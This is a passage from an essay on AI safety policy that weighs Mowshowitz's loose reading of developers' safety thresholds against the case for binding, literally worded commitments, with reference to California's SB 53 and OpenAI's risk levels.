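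In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the practice "mitigation by vibes" and gives the argument for it. Companies write thresholds before they know what the next model will be like, so a company that follows them rigidly will sometimes have to take expensive precautions that protect nobody. He also thinks Anthropic has made good decisions about safeguards so far. The loose reading has worked quite well for predicting what a company will do.

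The opposing view is that a commitment binds only if it is taken literally. A rule that applies only when the company agrees with it adds nothing to the company's judgment at the time, and that judgment is least reliable just before a release. Mowshowitz largely accepts this. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when crossing them seems not to count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find rationalisations. His loose reading is a prediction of how companies will behave, and he would prefer it to be wrong. He would still let companies relax a rule on good evidence, since a company that could never loosen its rules would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants a much stronger justification for changes made while a particular model is awaiting release.

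A company's leaders can ask what a threshold was meant to achieve, but employees and regulators have a further reason to insist on its literal wording, because they need specific text to cite if they think the company has broken its promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and that duty is hard to enforce if the company can decide later what a threshold was for and interpret it accordingly.

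This argument applies to labels that commit the developer to an action, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. It is much weaker for a rating such as "low", which carries no commitment and has no exact meaning that a developer could be held to.
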